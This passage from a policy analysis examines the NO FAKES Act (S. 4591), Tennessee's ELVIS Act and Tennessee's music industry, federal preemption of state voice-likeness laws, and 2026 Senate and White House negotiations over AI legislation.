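The bill's supporters reply that it already balances these interests. Roll Call reported that Coons called it a "real compromise" and argued that everyone should be able to decide how others use their voice and likeness. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office pointed to the exclusions and a new counter-notice procedure. SAG-AFTRA published an open letter of support with more than 16,000 signatures. TV Technology's *Broadcasters Back NO FAKES Act* quotes a letter in which broadcasters argued that fakes of trusted news presenters could ruin careers and distort public debate. They also said the bill has important exclusions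 for news and parody.

The broadcasters' example is a good reason for a federal remedy, since a convincing fake of a news presenter can harm both the presenter and the audience. But the right also covers replicas that deceive nobody. The exclusions only partly address the objection, because a platform can ignore them when it decides whether to comply with a notice.

TikTok and YouTube support the bill too, and TikTok praised its "clear, federal standard". Their support suggests that large platforms can manage the takedown system. It is weaker evidence that the bill protects speech, because wrongly removing a video mostly harms the person who made it.

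### How S. 4591 changed the text

The version of S. 4591 that the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee reported in June 2026 keeps the structure of Title XII but changes the takedown rules in several places:

| | Title XII, March 2026 | S. 4591, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender must consider news, parody and other exclusions | No | Yes |
| Representative must swear to having authority | No | Yes |
| How an uploader can contest a removal | Lawsuit within 14 days | Notarized counter-notice |
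| Penalty for a false counter-notice | None, as there is no counter-notice | At least $25,000 |
| Libraries, archives and nonprofit schools | No exemption | Exempt, with conditions |
| A site for user uploads that has not registered an agent | Treated as lacking good faith | Presumed to lack good faith, after 90 days to register |

The most useful change is to the takedown notice. A sender would have to state a good faith belief that no exclusion applies, and sending a notice without considering the exclusions would count as a misrepresentation. Harris would have to consider whether Kohls's video was a parody before sending a notice about it, but she would owe nothing if she honestly reached the wrong conclusion.

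The counter-notice procedure is a weaker improvement. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* called it the most significant change in the bill and noted that Congress modeled it on copyright law. But the uploader would need a physical signature witnessed in person by a notary, while the sender of the original notice could sign electronically. Copyright law accepts an electronic signature, as the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* pointed out.

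The uploader would also have to give an address, telephone number and email address, explain which exclusion or defense applies, and accept a federal court's jurisdiction. The platform would send a copy to the person who complained before restoring the material. An anonymous satirist would therefore have to reveal her identity to the politician she had mocked. If she had not considered the legal issues in good faith, she could owe $25,000, five times the fixed damages for posting the video.

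A valid counter-notice would not guarantee the video's return either. The draft's restoration provision applies only if the platform "opts to replace" the material, and it requires a wait of at least 14 days but sets no deadline. Holland & Knight (2026) described a more generous rule, under which the platform restores the content if nobody sues within 14 days. Current copyright law sets a maximum of 14 business days and gives platforms a reason to restore material, since doing so protects them from claims by the uploader.

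The delay would matter most before an election. Suppose a candidate had a parody video removed on 23 October 2028, and its maker sent a notarized counter-notice two days later. The platform could not restore the video until 8 November, the day after the election. If the candidate sued in the meantime, the video would have to stay down longer.

S. 4591 gives libraries most of what they requested. In its *NO FAKES Letter* (2025), the Library Copyright Alliance asked for an exemption from liability and for "education" to be added to the list of protected purposes. The bill exempts qualifying nonprofit libraries and archives, and accredited nonprofit schools and universities acting without a commercial purpose. It does not add "education" to the list, so a commercial education company or an independent teacher on YouTube would still have to rely on another exclusion, such as scholarship.

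The bill also protects people and companies, other than online services, from liability if they remove a replica as soon as feasible after learning of the violation. A newspaper that unknowingly published a fake could avoid liability by promptly deleting it, but the person depicted would get no damages for the period before the newspaper discovered the violation.

Blackburn and Coons made further changes in a manager's amendment, a package of revisions that the Senate committee adopted without objection. Besides the rules on coincidental resemblance and dead performers, the amendment bars creditors from using bankruptcy or debt collection to take a living person's replica right. It also defines user uploads to exclude characters and other material that players create within a video game. A game company would therefore not need a takedown system just because players can make avatars that resemble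 celebrities, but it could still be liable if it knew about an unauthorized replica and left it up.

The amendment leaves three objections largely unanswered: a clear AI label is not a defense, the parody exclusion depends on "the public interest", and a complainant can identify an anonymous uploader without a judge's approval. It also would not help the woman with the birthday clip, because she deliberately imitated a famous voice.

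## Tennessee's music industry, the ELVIS Act and the draft's effect on state law

Tennessee has had its own law against voice cloning, the ELVIS Act, since July 2024. Blackburn's defense of it helped defeat a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025. Her draft would keep the Act in force alongside the new federal right. That would suit Tennessee's singers, but it conflicts with her promise of one federal rulebook.

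### The size of the industry

Music contributed about $7 billion to Tennessee's economy in 2024, a little more than 1% of the total, according to the Tennessee Entertainment Commission's *Impact of the Creative Economy in Tennessee* (2025). The commission, a state agency, counted 23,737 music jobs and nearly 1,500 business locations. California, New York, Texas and Florida have more music jobs, but no state has a larger share of its workers in music.

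| Part of the industry | Jobs in 2024 | Change since 2019 | Average yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent artists, writers and performers | 11,873 | +43% | $53,455 |
| Musical groups and artists | 5,143 | +4% | $131,759 |
| Music publishers | 2,975 | +42% | $96,836 |
| Record production and distribution | 2,315 | +43% | $137,326 |
| Recording studios | 1,105 | +65% | $49,917 |
| Other sound recording | 326 | +22% | $69,570 |

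Most self-employed songwriters are in the first group, which has half the jobs. That group is based on a federal category that also covers novelists, painters and actors, so the total probably includes many people outside music. Session musicians, who are paid to play on other artists' recordings, have no category of their own. TNECD's *Entertainment Industry* (2026), a summary from the state's economic development department, still uses 2024 data.

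Some other counts are much larger because they use a broader definition of the industry. The Nashville Area Chamber of Commerce counted 80,757 music and entertainment jobs in the Nashville area alone in 2020, more than three times the state's figure for all of Tennessee. In August 2026, Visit Knoxville (2026) announced a study estimating that music supports 14,035 jobs and $2.95 billion of output in 16 counties of East Tennessee. Such studies often include jobs at suppliers and tourist businesses, so their totals are not comparable with the state's.

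### How AI affects each group

AI training affects songwriters and publishers because developers copy their songs. The lawsuits over this copying include two that the publisher Reservoir filed in October 2026, one against Suno over about 1,050 songs and one against Anthropic (Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026)). The songs include some by Johnny Cash.

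Unlicensed training can also hurt record labels, but they own large catalogs that they can license. Suno made its v6 models with Warner, BMG and Believe and plans to retire its older ones (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music*, 2026). Universal and Sony, the two major labels without a Suno deal, sued over the new model within two weeks of its September release (Schwarzkopp, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, 2026). The industry had long been skeptical of AI music and now felt forced to cooperate with it, according to Stenlund's *Skivbranschen tvingas närma sig AI-musik* (2026).

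Session musicians have a weaker position. A guitarist who played on a hit usually owns no copyright in the song or the recording, so he has nothing to license. He would depend on a union agreement or the label for a share of any AI income, and the musicians' union is already suing Warner and Universal over their settlement money. AI can also replace his work. Nashville songwriters often hire a band and a singer to record a demo for pitching a song to a star, but they can now generate the demo in minutes. The state's 2024 job figures are too old to show how much work musicians have lost as a result.

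Singers face voice clones, which Title XII covers, and everyone who earns streaming royalties faces competition from AI-made songs. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. These tracks attract only 1–3% of Deezer's streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, usually because someone used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. Deezer does not pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent.

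Most streaming services divide a pool of money according to each track's share of streams. If Deezer excluded 85% of the AI streams, the remaining AI streams would make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of the total. A songwriter who would otherwise earn $10,000 from Deezer would lose about $15 to $45. On a service that had the same share of AI streams and paid for the fraudulent ones too, she would lose $100 to $300.

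These losses are small so far, but they could be larger on other services, because Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of about 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track in a playlist is weak evidence of how much people listen to AI music, but the gap suggests that many do not recognize it.

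Forecasts are much gloomier. A study by CISAC, the international federation of royalty societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, worth up to €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. Deezer took part in the study and sells software that detects AI music, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the threat. Its low figure for actual listening is more credible because it runs against that interest.

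The draft would do little about competition from lawful AI music. An AI song could still compete with human musicians for streams if it came from a fully licensed model, copied no existing song and cloned no voice.

### What the ELVIS Act changed

Tennessee passed its Personal Rights Protection Act in 1984, after courts disagreed about whether Elvis Presley's publicity rights survived his death. The act gave everyone a property right in their name, photograph and likeness, but did not mention voices and mainly targeted advertising and merchandise. In March 2024, Governor Bill Lee signed the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), which renamed the law the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act.

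The ELVIS Act added voice to Tennessee's right of publicity. It defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the sound is the person's actual voice or a simulation. The definition does not mention AI, so a human impersonator's performance can qualify.

The ELVIS Act also extended liability beyond advertising. Anyone who publishes or performs a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person has not authorized it, can be sued. A fan who posts a song with a cloned voice can be liable even if he sells nothing.

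Under a third change, someone who offers software or another tool can be liable if its primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. An app that imitates only Dolly Parton would be covered unless she had approved it, but a program that clones any voice a user uploads probably would not. The ELVIS Act has no equivalent of Title XII's test for how a provider markets its tool.

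Tennessee's 1984 law left a gap in protection for voices, especially in songs that weren't advertisements. Fowler and Fowler (2025), in *Why Tennessee's ELVIS Act Is the King of Artificial Intelligence Protections*, argued that under existing law anyone could imitate a famous voice in a new work without legal consequences. That is too strong for the country as a whole, because in 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue under California law over a sound-alike in a Ford advertisement.

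Under the ELVIS Act, the person imitated, their heirs, and record companies with exclusive contracts can sue. Title XII has a similar rule for record companies. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, noted that a court can triple the damages if someone knowingly uses a voice without authorization. If the person imitated served in the armed forces, as Presley and Cash did, the court can add attorney's fees. The ELVIS Act has no fixed minimum payment like Title XII's $5,000, so a little-known singer may struggle to prove a loss large enough to justify suing.

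Tennessee law protects dead singers more generously than the draft would. The state's right in a person's voice and likeness lasts for ten years after death, then continues until the heirs go two years without using it commercially. Keeping an old recording on sale counts as use. Presley's estate could therefore keep its Tennessee right indefinitely, while Title XII would probably give it no federal right.

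The ELVIS Act has exceptions for news, commentary, satire, parody, fleeting uses and portrayals of a person in a film or other audiovisual work. Each applies only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment". A comedian who relied on the parody exception would therefore still have to show that the First Amendment protects her use. Title XII of the draft would give her a standalone exclusion, although with a vague condition about the public interest.

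### The Johnny Cash lawsuit

Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola in Nashville in November 2025. American Songwriter called the suit the first major case under the ELVIS Act. The estate alleges that the company hired a tribute singer to imitate Cash in a college football commercial, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit over sound-alike singer*. The estate wants damages and an order to stop the commercial. It does not allege that Coca-Cola used AI.

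In its May 2026 reply, Coca-Cola admitted that the voice was not Cash's but denied infringing his rights, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash ‘sound-alike’ claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit*. It argued that the First Amendment bars the claims and that federal law preempts the state-law claims. The company could base the preemption argument on the Copyright Act, which allows sound-alike recordings. If a court accepted that argument, Tennessee singers could lose protection against human imitators without any new law from Congress.

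The estate could not have used Title XII against the commercial, because a human singer is not a digital replica. For a singer worried about impersonators, the Tennessee law is more useful than the federal one would be.

### How the ELVIS Act shaped the 2025 moratorium fight

Blackburn worked on musicians' pay long before AI became an issue. She cosponsored the Fair Play Fair Pay Act as a House member in 2017 and has backed the similar American Music Fairness Act in the Senate. Both bills would make AM and FM radio stations pay performers and labels for playing their recordings. Stations currently pay only for the underlying songs. Neither bill has become law.

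In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. The same month, Blackburn led a hearing at which the Tennessee country singer Martina McBride urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act (Senator Blackburn's office, *Tennessee Artist Martina McBride Urges Congress to Pass Blackburn’s NO FAKES Act*, 2025). The moratorium could have blocked enforcement of Tennessee's ELVIS Act before Congress had passed a federal protection.

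Blackburn made this argument at a press conference with Cantwell on 18 June. She called the ELVIS Act "very similar to that very first NO FAKES Act" and said the moratorium would stop Tennessee from implementing it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025). Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, warned that technology companies could also use the moratorium to contest ordinary consumer protection cases involving AI.

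Ted Cruz, who led the effort to keep the moratorium in the Senate bill, insisted that his text did not affect the ELVIS Act "in any way" (Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025)). Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn had privately sent Cruz a proposal for a two-year moratorium that exempted existing state AI laws such as the ELVIS Act.

On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium on state AI laws. Their text exempted "generally applicable" laws, such as those on child safety and rights over a person's voice and likeness. Blackburn welcomed the change as protection for "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", according to The Hill. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

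That condition could have defeated the purpose of the deal. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act probably burdened AI disproportionately because it almost exclusively targets AI systems and their output. Tennessee could reasonably have replied that the Act's definition of a voice is not limited to AI. But it would have had to defend the law in court, where any AI company facing a claim could raise the issue.

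Blackburn withdrew from the deal within 24 hours. She cited "problems with the language", while Cruz blamed outside interests and said Trump had called it a "terrific agreement" (WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*). Both explanations could be true, because Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had warned publicly that the compromise could still suspend the ELVIS Act (the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*).

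Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, her cosponsor on the NO FAKES Act, cast the only vote against it. Fewer senators had opposed the moratorium than the vote suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove it after the deal collapsed. Still, the vote was a clear defeat for Microsoft and Meta, which had made the moratorium a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

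In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, Blackburn (2025) accepted that federal law should eventually replace state rules. She wrote that states had every right to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as the NO FAKES Act. When she wrote her own draft eight months later, she had to decide how much state law to displace.

### Which voice laws would survive

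Senator Blackburn's office published a draft that is cautious on this point. Section 1202(g) would preempt state claims that protect a person's voice or visual likeness from a digital replica "in an expressive work". It would then preserve:

- claims about digital replicas that existed under state statutes or court decisions on the day before enactment;
- existing claims against the makers of tools that can produce replicas; and
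- claims under statutes specifically regulating sexually explicit or election-related replicas, including statutes that states pass later.

This resembles Blackburn's private proposal to Cruz, which also exempted existing laws. However, her proposed pause would have ended after two years, while section 1202(g) has no end date.

The ELVIS Act would probably survive in full. The draft preserves existing claims "regarding" a digital replica, and a lawsuit over a cloned voice fits that description, even though a defendant might object that the Act never uses the term "digital replica". The Act's rule on toolmakers fits the draft's separate exception for tools.

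A later Tennessee amendment would be more vulnerable to preemption. Suppose Blackburn, as governor, signed a 2028 law making companies liable for any voice cloning program that doesn't check whether users have permission. The draft preserves claims over such tools only if they existed before its enactment, which implies that it would displace newer ones. Tennessee could reply that the program is not itself an "expressive work", so the preemption rule doesn't apply. That reading is closer to the text, but it would leave the exception for existing claims with little purpose.

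If Tennessee added a $10,000 minimum award to its existing claim for cloned songs, a court would have to decide whether the amendment created a new cause of action or only changed the remedy for an old one, because the draft does not address this. Tennessee could avoid the risk by amending its law before Congress acted.

California and New York would also keep their current laws under the March draft. Since January 2025, California has let heirs sue for at least $10,000 over an unauthorized replica of a dead celebrity in a film or sound recording. New York tightened its rules on replicas of dead performers in December 2025. The 2025 NO FAKES bill would not have preserved New York's change, because its exception for state law covered only claims that existed on 2 January 2025.

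Both states also restrict contracts that let a company use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. These rules can apply to new replica performances under old contracts, which Title XII would not cover. A California singer who signed away her voice "in any technology" in 2020 might therefore have protection under state law that Title XII would not give her. Section 1202(g) probably would not displace these state rules, because it displaces causes of action and the rules make contract terms unenforceable.

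| Law or claim | Probable result under section 1202(g) |
|---|---|
| ELVIS Act claim over a cloned song | Survives |
| Cash estate's claim over a human singer | Unaffected |
| California's and New York's current replica laws | Survive |
| New Tennessee liability for voice cloning programs, passed in 2028 | Uncertain |
| First replica law in another state, passed in 2028 | Preempted for songs and films |
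| Election deepfake law passed in 2028 | Survives |

The draft does not define "expressive work". A state could probably still pass a new law on cloned voices in advertisements if courts held that advertisements are not expressive. But an advertiser could argue that a commercial with a story and an original song is as expressive as a short film.

### The conflict with section 1701

Section 1701 could undo much of this preemption. It preserves "any generally applicable law" and begins with "notwithstanding any other provision of this Act", words that normally make a clause override conflicting ones. If a state voice law is generally applicable, section 1701 would preserve it even if the state passed it after the Act's enactment.

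The draft does not define "generally applicable" either. Its wording resembles the 2025 compromise, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* quotes. The draft drops the compromise's burden test, but also the list that expressly included voice and likeness laws. Its remaining examples are court-made law and "sectoral governance", which probably means rules for particular industries.

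Tennessee could make a good case that the ELVIS Act is generally applicable, because the law protects everyone, covers any medium and applies whether or not the imitator used AI. The case would be much weaker for a new state law limited to AI clones. A state could therefore try to avoid preemption by banning all unauthorized voice imitation, even if its real concern was AI.

A judge would probably resist that result because it would leave section 1202(g)'s preemption rule with little effect. Courts often let a specific clause prevail over a general one, and section 1202(g) is the more specific. But that principle is harder to apply when Congress has written that the general clause prevails. Congress could solve the problem by exempting section 1202(g) from section 1701.

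Section 1701 is headed "Preemption", but it does not preempt anything. A state AI law that fails the "generally applicable" test would lose the clause's protection, but it would still stand unless another part of the draft displaced it. California, for example, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. That law would probably survive because Title XIII has no preemption clause and a developer could obey both laws by publishing the information and answering subpoenas.

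### One rulebook or several

Film studios and online platforms would still face several sets of rules for voices. The biographical exclusion in Title XII would probably protect a studio that cloned Kenny Rogers's speaking voice for a film about him, but only from a federal claim. If his heirs sued under the ELVIS Act, the studio would need to show that the First Amendment protected the film. It might also face separate claims in California.

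Title XII's safe harbor would protect platforms that host cloned songs only from liability under the federal title, and the ELVIS Act has no equivalent. Promptly removing a song after a notice would still help in Tennessee, because liability there requires knowledge that the use was unauthorized, and platforms often learn this from a notice. But the draft would later repeal section 230, which some courts have accepted as a defense to state publicity claims, so platforms could end up with less protection from state lawsuits than they have now.

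Keeping the state laws would clearly benefit performers. A Nashville singer could use Title XII for its takedown procedure and fixed damages, and the ELVIS Act against human impersonators. Presley's heirs would keep a right that they probably would not have under the federal title. Title XII would also give singers in states with no replica law their first dependable remedy.

The drawback is that the draft would partly lock in the current differences between states. Tennessee, California and New York could keep their stronger rules, but a state that had not acted before enactment could not later give its singers the same claims over cloned songs unless section 1701 preserved its law. States would therefore have a reason to legislate quickly, before they knew which rules worked.

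The draft creates a national minimum for digital replicas, with stronger rules in some states, so "one federal rulebook" describes it poorly. Congress could create a single rulebook for voices by making Title XII replace all state claims over digital replicas. That would simplify compliance for studios and platforms, but it would remove parts of the ELVIS Act that Blackburn fought to protect in 2025.

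## Negotiations with the White House and action in the Senate

Blackburn presented her draft as a bill to enact President Trump's agenda, and she needed his support to pass it. Two days after she released it, the White House published its own advice to Congress, which contradicted her draft on the central copyright question. The negotiations that followed focused on the NO FAKES Act, which Senator Ted Cruz blocked in the autumn.

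### The White House framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a short list of recommendations without bill text. In it, the administration said it believes that training AI models on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, but it acknowledged that others disagree and supported letting the courts decide. It also asked Congress not to take any action that would affect how judges resolve the fair use question. Title XV would settle that question for all new training, so it directly conflicts with the framework.

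The Justice Department later argued the administration's side in the OpenAI litigation. That was consistent with the framework, because a judge would still decide.

Title XIV's consent rule also fits the framework poorly, because it would restrict training even if courts ruled that training was fair use. The bill and the framework are closer on AI output. The White House wanted to protect creators from output that infringes their work without undermining lawful innovation and free expression. Title XV has the same aim, but its phrase "derives from" could make much more output unlawful.

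The White House also suggested that Congress let copyright owners negotiate with AI companies as a group without violating antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree on prices. If 500 independent songwriters jointly demanded a fee for training on their songs, a developer could accuse them of price fixing. ASCAP and BMI have operated under court-supervised antitrust settlements since 1941, but those settlements concern licenses for public performances of songs, not AI training.

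However, the White House did not want Congress to decide when or whether developers need a license. That would leave the songwriters with little bargaining power, because a developer that expected to win on fair use could refuse to pay any of the 500. Blackburn's draft, by contrast, would let each songwriter refuse permission, but its creator titles have no antitrust exemption, so the 500 would have to negotiate separately or risk a lawsuit. Combining the two proposals would help small copyright owners more than either would alone, but the White House's position on fair use rules that out.

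The two plans mostly agree on voice and likeness. The White House asked Congress to consider a federal framework against the unauthorized distribution or commercial use of AI-generated replicas. This framework might be broader than Title XII, since it could cover "other identifiable attributes" as well as voice and likeness. The White House also wanted clear exceptions for parody, satire, news and other expressive works protected by the First Amendment, and safeguards against abuse of the framework to suppress speech. Title XII has exceptions and a penalty for false notices, but some of the exceptions have vague conditions.

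*Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), from the record labels' trade group RIAA, counted the White House's framework as support for the bill. The White House had endorsed the idea of the kind of right the bill would create, but it did not name the NO FAKES Act and asked Congress only to "consider" a law.

| Subject | White House framework | Blackburn's draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | Courts should decide whether it is fair use | Unauthorized training is never fair use |
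| Collective licensing | Congress should consider allowing it, without deciding when developers need a license | Developers need permission, but owners get no collective system |
| Voice and likeness | Congress should consider a federal right with clear speech exceptions | Creates the right, with conditions on the exceptions |
| Training records and provenance labels | No recommendation | Subpoenas, labels and a consent rule |

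The law firm Alston & Bird concluded that the draft generally reflected the White House's priorities, with notable differences on copyright, developers' liability and the repeal of Section 230. That is a fair description of the whole draft, but most of what Blackburn offered creators concerned copyright, where the draft differed from those priorities.

The framework was also stricter than the draft on state law. The White House wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but let states enforce general laws against fraud and protect children and consumers. It also thought states should not unduly burden people's use of AI for things they could lawfully do without it. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would probably pass that test because it also covers human impersonators. Its rule on toolmakers might be preempted, though, because the White House also wanted to stop states from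 penalizing developers for what other people do with their models. Tennessee could argue that the rule penalizes developers for their own decision to offer a cloning tool.

### Who endorsed the draft

On 22 April, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published a press release, *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), listing 22 organizations and one former FBI agent who supported the draft. Ten of the organizations represent creators or copyright owners. Blackburn said in the release that the draft would accomplish the goals in Trump's framework, but she did not mention the conflict over fair use.

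The supporters' statements show that they were not all endorsing the same thing:

- **The whole bill, mainly for its creator provisions.** The Nashville Songwriters Association International called for Congress to adopt it, and the Authors Guild encouraged Congress to advance it.
- **Particular creator provisions.** The Copyright Alliance singled out the rules on AI training. David Israelite of the National Music Publishers' Association praised the protection from "fake fair use arguments".
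- **Blackburn's work in general.** The Motion Picture Association and BMI thanked her and looked forward to working with her, but their statements did not ask Congress to pass the draft.
- **Other parts of the bill.** ParentsSOS, a group of bereaved parents, supported the children's safety rules. The AI Policy Network and Encode AI emphasized testing and national security. None of these three mentioned copyright or voice cloning.

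The Article III Project, a conservative legal group, was unusual in praising nearly all of the draft, including its rules on political bias, training data and deepfakes. Its support suggests that some of Trump's allies did not see the copyright provisions as a reason to reject the draft.

The RIAA exaggerated the legal basis for Title XV when it said the draft would protect creators from unlicensed training "as courts have made clear is required". By April 2026, the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had both ruled for developers on training, though for different reasons.

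The Foundation for American Innovation rejected the draft outright, calling it a disaster largely because of how Title XV would affect AI developers. The White House never formally rejected the draft, but its advice on fair use amounted in practice to a rejection of Title XV, since Trump would have had to sign any bill.

The endorsements therefore show the coalition Blackburn wanted more clearly than they show support for each title. If she gave up the ban on fair use, groups that had joined for the children's safety rules had no reason to leave, but the publishers and authors did, because Title XV would have changed their position in the lawsuits over training more than any other part of the bill.

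### The June package

In early June, Blackburn and the White House were negotiating a smaller package. She wanted three things from Congress:

- the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to children;
- the NO FAKES Act; and
- age verification.

In return, the White House would get federal preemption of some state AI laws. Neither side had gotten what it wanted on its own. The Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax bill in 2025. KOSA had 73 cosponsors, according to Roll Call, but had not reached a vote in committee or on the Senate floor.

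Mitchell (2026) reported on 17 June, in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, that Blackburn would introduce the package soon. The package was to include the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check users' ages.

It is unclear how long the preemption would have lasted. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, put it at three years and cited Axios. But in their Axios article, Fischer and Flynn gave that period for a separate House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The figure may have come from confusing the two proposals.

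The scope of preemption was also uncertain. Blackburn's spokesperson denied that the package would preempt all laws on AI or child safety. Her office called the approach "subject-matter" preemption, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. This apparently meant that states could not regulate the subjects the package covered. If voice cloning was one of those subjects, the survival of the ELVIS Act would have depended on exceptions that were not public.

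Section 1701 of the March draft preserved generally applicable state laws and offered the White House little preemption. By June, Blackburn was offering more preemption and asking for fewer creator protections.

The institute urged the administration to walk away, arguing that Trump would win relief from state AI laws at the expense of Americans' freedom to speak online. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) cited sources who said that advocacy groups supporting the children's bills were uncomfortable with preempting state laws. Factions within the White House also disagreed about how many state laws to preempt.

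The House was another obstacle. Its Energy and Commerce Committee released a competing children's package, the KIDS Act, without KOSA's duty to prevent harm. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* had already described the committee's plans as a sign that House leaders were not aligned with the Senate. Even if Blackburn and Trump had agreed, they would have had to persuade House Republicans to accept that duty.

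### What happened to the other creator titles

These accounts of the June package name only one of the four creator titles, the NO FAKES Act. They do not mention the subpoenas for training records, the provenance labels or the ban on fair use. They also leave unclear whether Blackburn dropped Titles XIII to XV, meant to return to them later, or was still negotiating over them in private.

Title XV was most likely left out because of the White House's position. The president had told Congress to leave fair use to the courts, so he had little reason to accept a ban in a deal meant to help the AI industry. Titles XIII and XIV were less contentious, but adding them would have prolonged an already difficult negotiation.

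The TRAIN Act and the COPIED Act could still pass after being left out of the package, because both were already before the Senate as separate bills.

Title XV had no such alternative. The closest existing bill was the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025. It would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without consent. This provision is closer to the right to sue in Blackburn's December 2025 outline than to a change in the fair use test.

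### S. 4591 in committee

While the talks continued, Coons and seven other Democrats joined Blackburn and seven other Republicans in introducing the voice and likeness title as a separate bill, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026. Manatt counted it as the fourth version in about three years and thought new supporters in media and technology might give it its best chance yet.

Representatives María Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 8915, the same day. It went to the House Judiciary Committee and had not advanced further by June.

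The Senate Judiciary Committee approved S. 4591 on 18 June by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office described the approval as unanimous (*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). The music trade magazine MusicRow used the headline *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (Hollabaugh, 2026).

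Those descriptions made the bill look more secure than it was. Only a committee had acted, and four of its members raised concerns while letting the bill advance. Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, worried mainly about free speech. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, thought the revised text was much better but wanted more work on the duties of music streaming services, video game developers and platforms of different sizes.

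Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the committee's chairman, sent the amended bill to the full Senate on 24 June, according to the U.S. Congress' *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate could then debate it whenever the majority leader, John Thune, chose to schedule it.

### Cruz's objections on the Senate floor

The broader package stalled over the summer. Cruz told Trump in an Oval Office meeting that it had no realistic path through the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relied on reporting by Politico. As chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz was well placed to block it.

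By late September, Republican leaders showed little interest in passing an AI law quickly. After Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised only that Congress would continue to "assess and further deliberate", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He was talking about AI regulation in general, so his remarks did not rule out a vote on voice-cloning legislation, but they gave its sponsors little encouragement.

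The next day, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the NO FAKES Act by unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote and days of debate. A single senator can block such a request by objecting, and Cruz did. He argued that the bill was not ready and could threaten satire by publications such as The Onion, as well as AI-generated images like those Trump often shares. He offered to work with Blackburn on the text.

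Blackburn replied that the bill would not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The bill was procedurally ready, having been through hearings and a committee vote, but the committee had approved it without resolving the free speech concerns Cruz raised in June.

Cruz may also have had a tactical reason to object. The day before, he had blocked a Democratic bill to create an AI Safety Board, arguing partly that federal AI standards must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He was writing his own bill on catastrophic AI risks with Thune and Amy Klobuchar, one of Blackburn's original partners on the NO FAKES Act. If Congress passed the NO FAKES Act separately, Cruz would lose something he could offer its supporters in return for preemption. This is an inference, and his free speech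 objection is enough to explain his opposition.

Cruz objected to unanimous consent again on 17 November. The sponsors could still bring the bill to a vote over his objection, but Thune would have to schedule it, and if Cruz insisted on extended debate, 60 senators would have to vote to end it. Even a bill with many supporters can stall without floor time. KOSA had 73 cosponsors, more than enough to end debate, yet the Senate had not voted on it.

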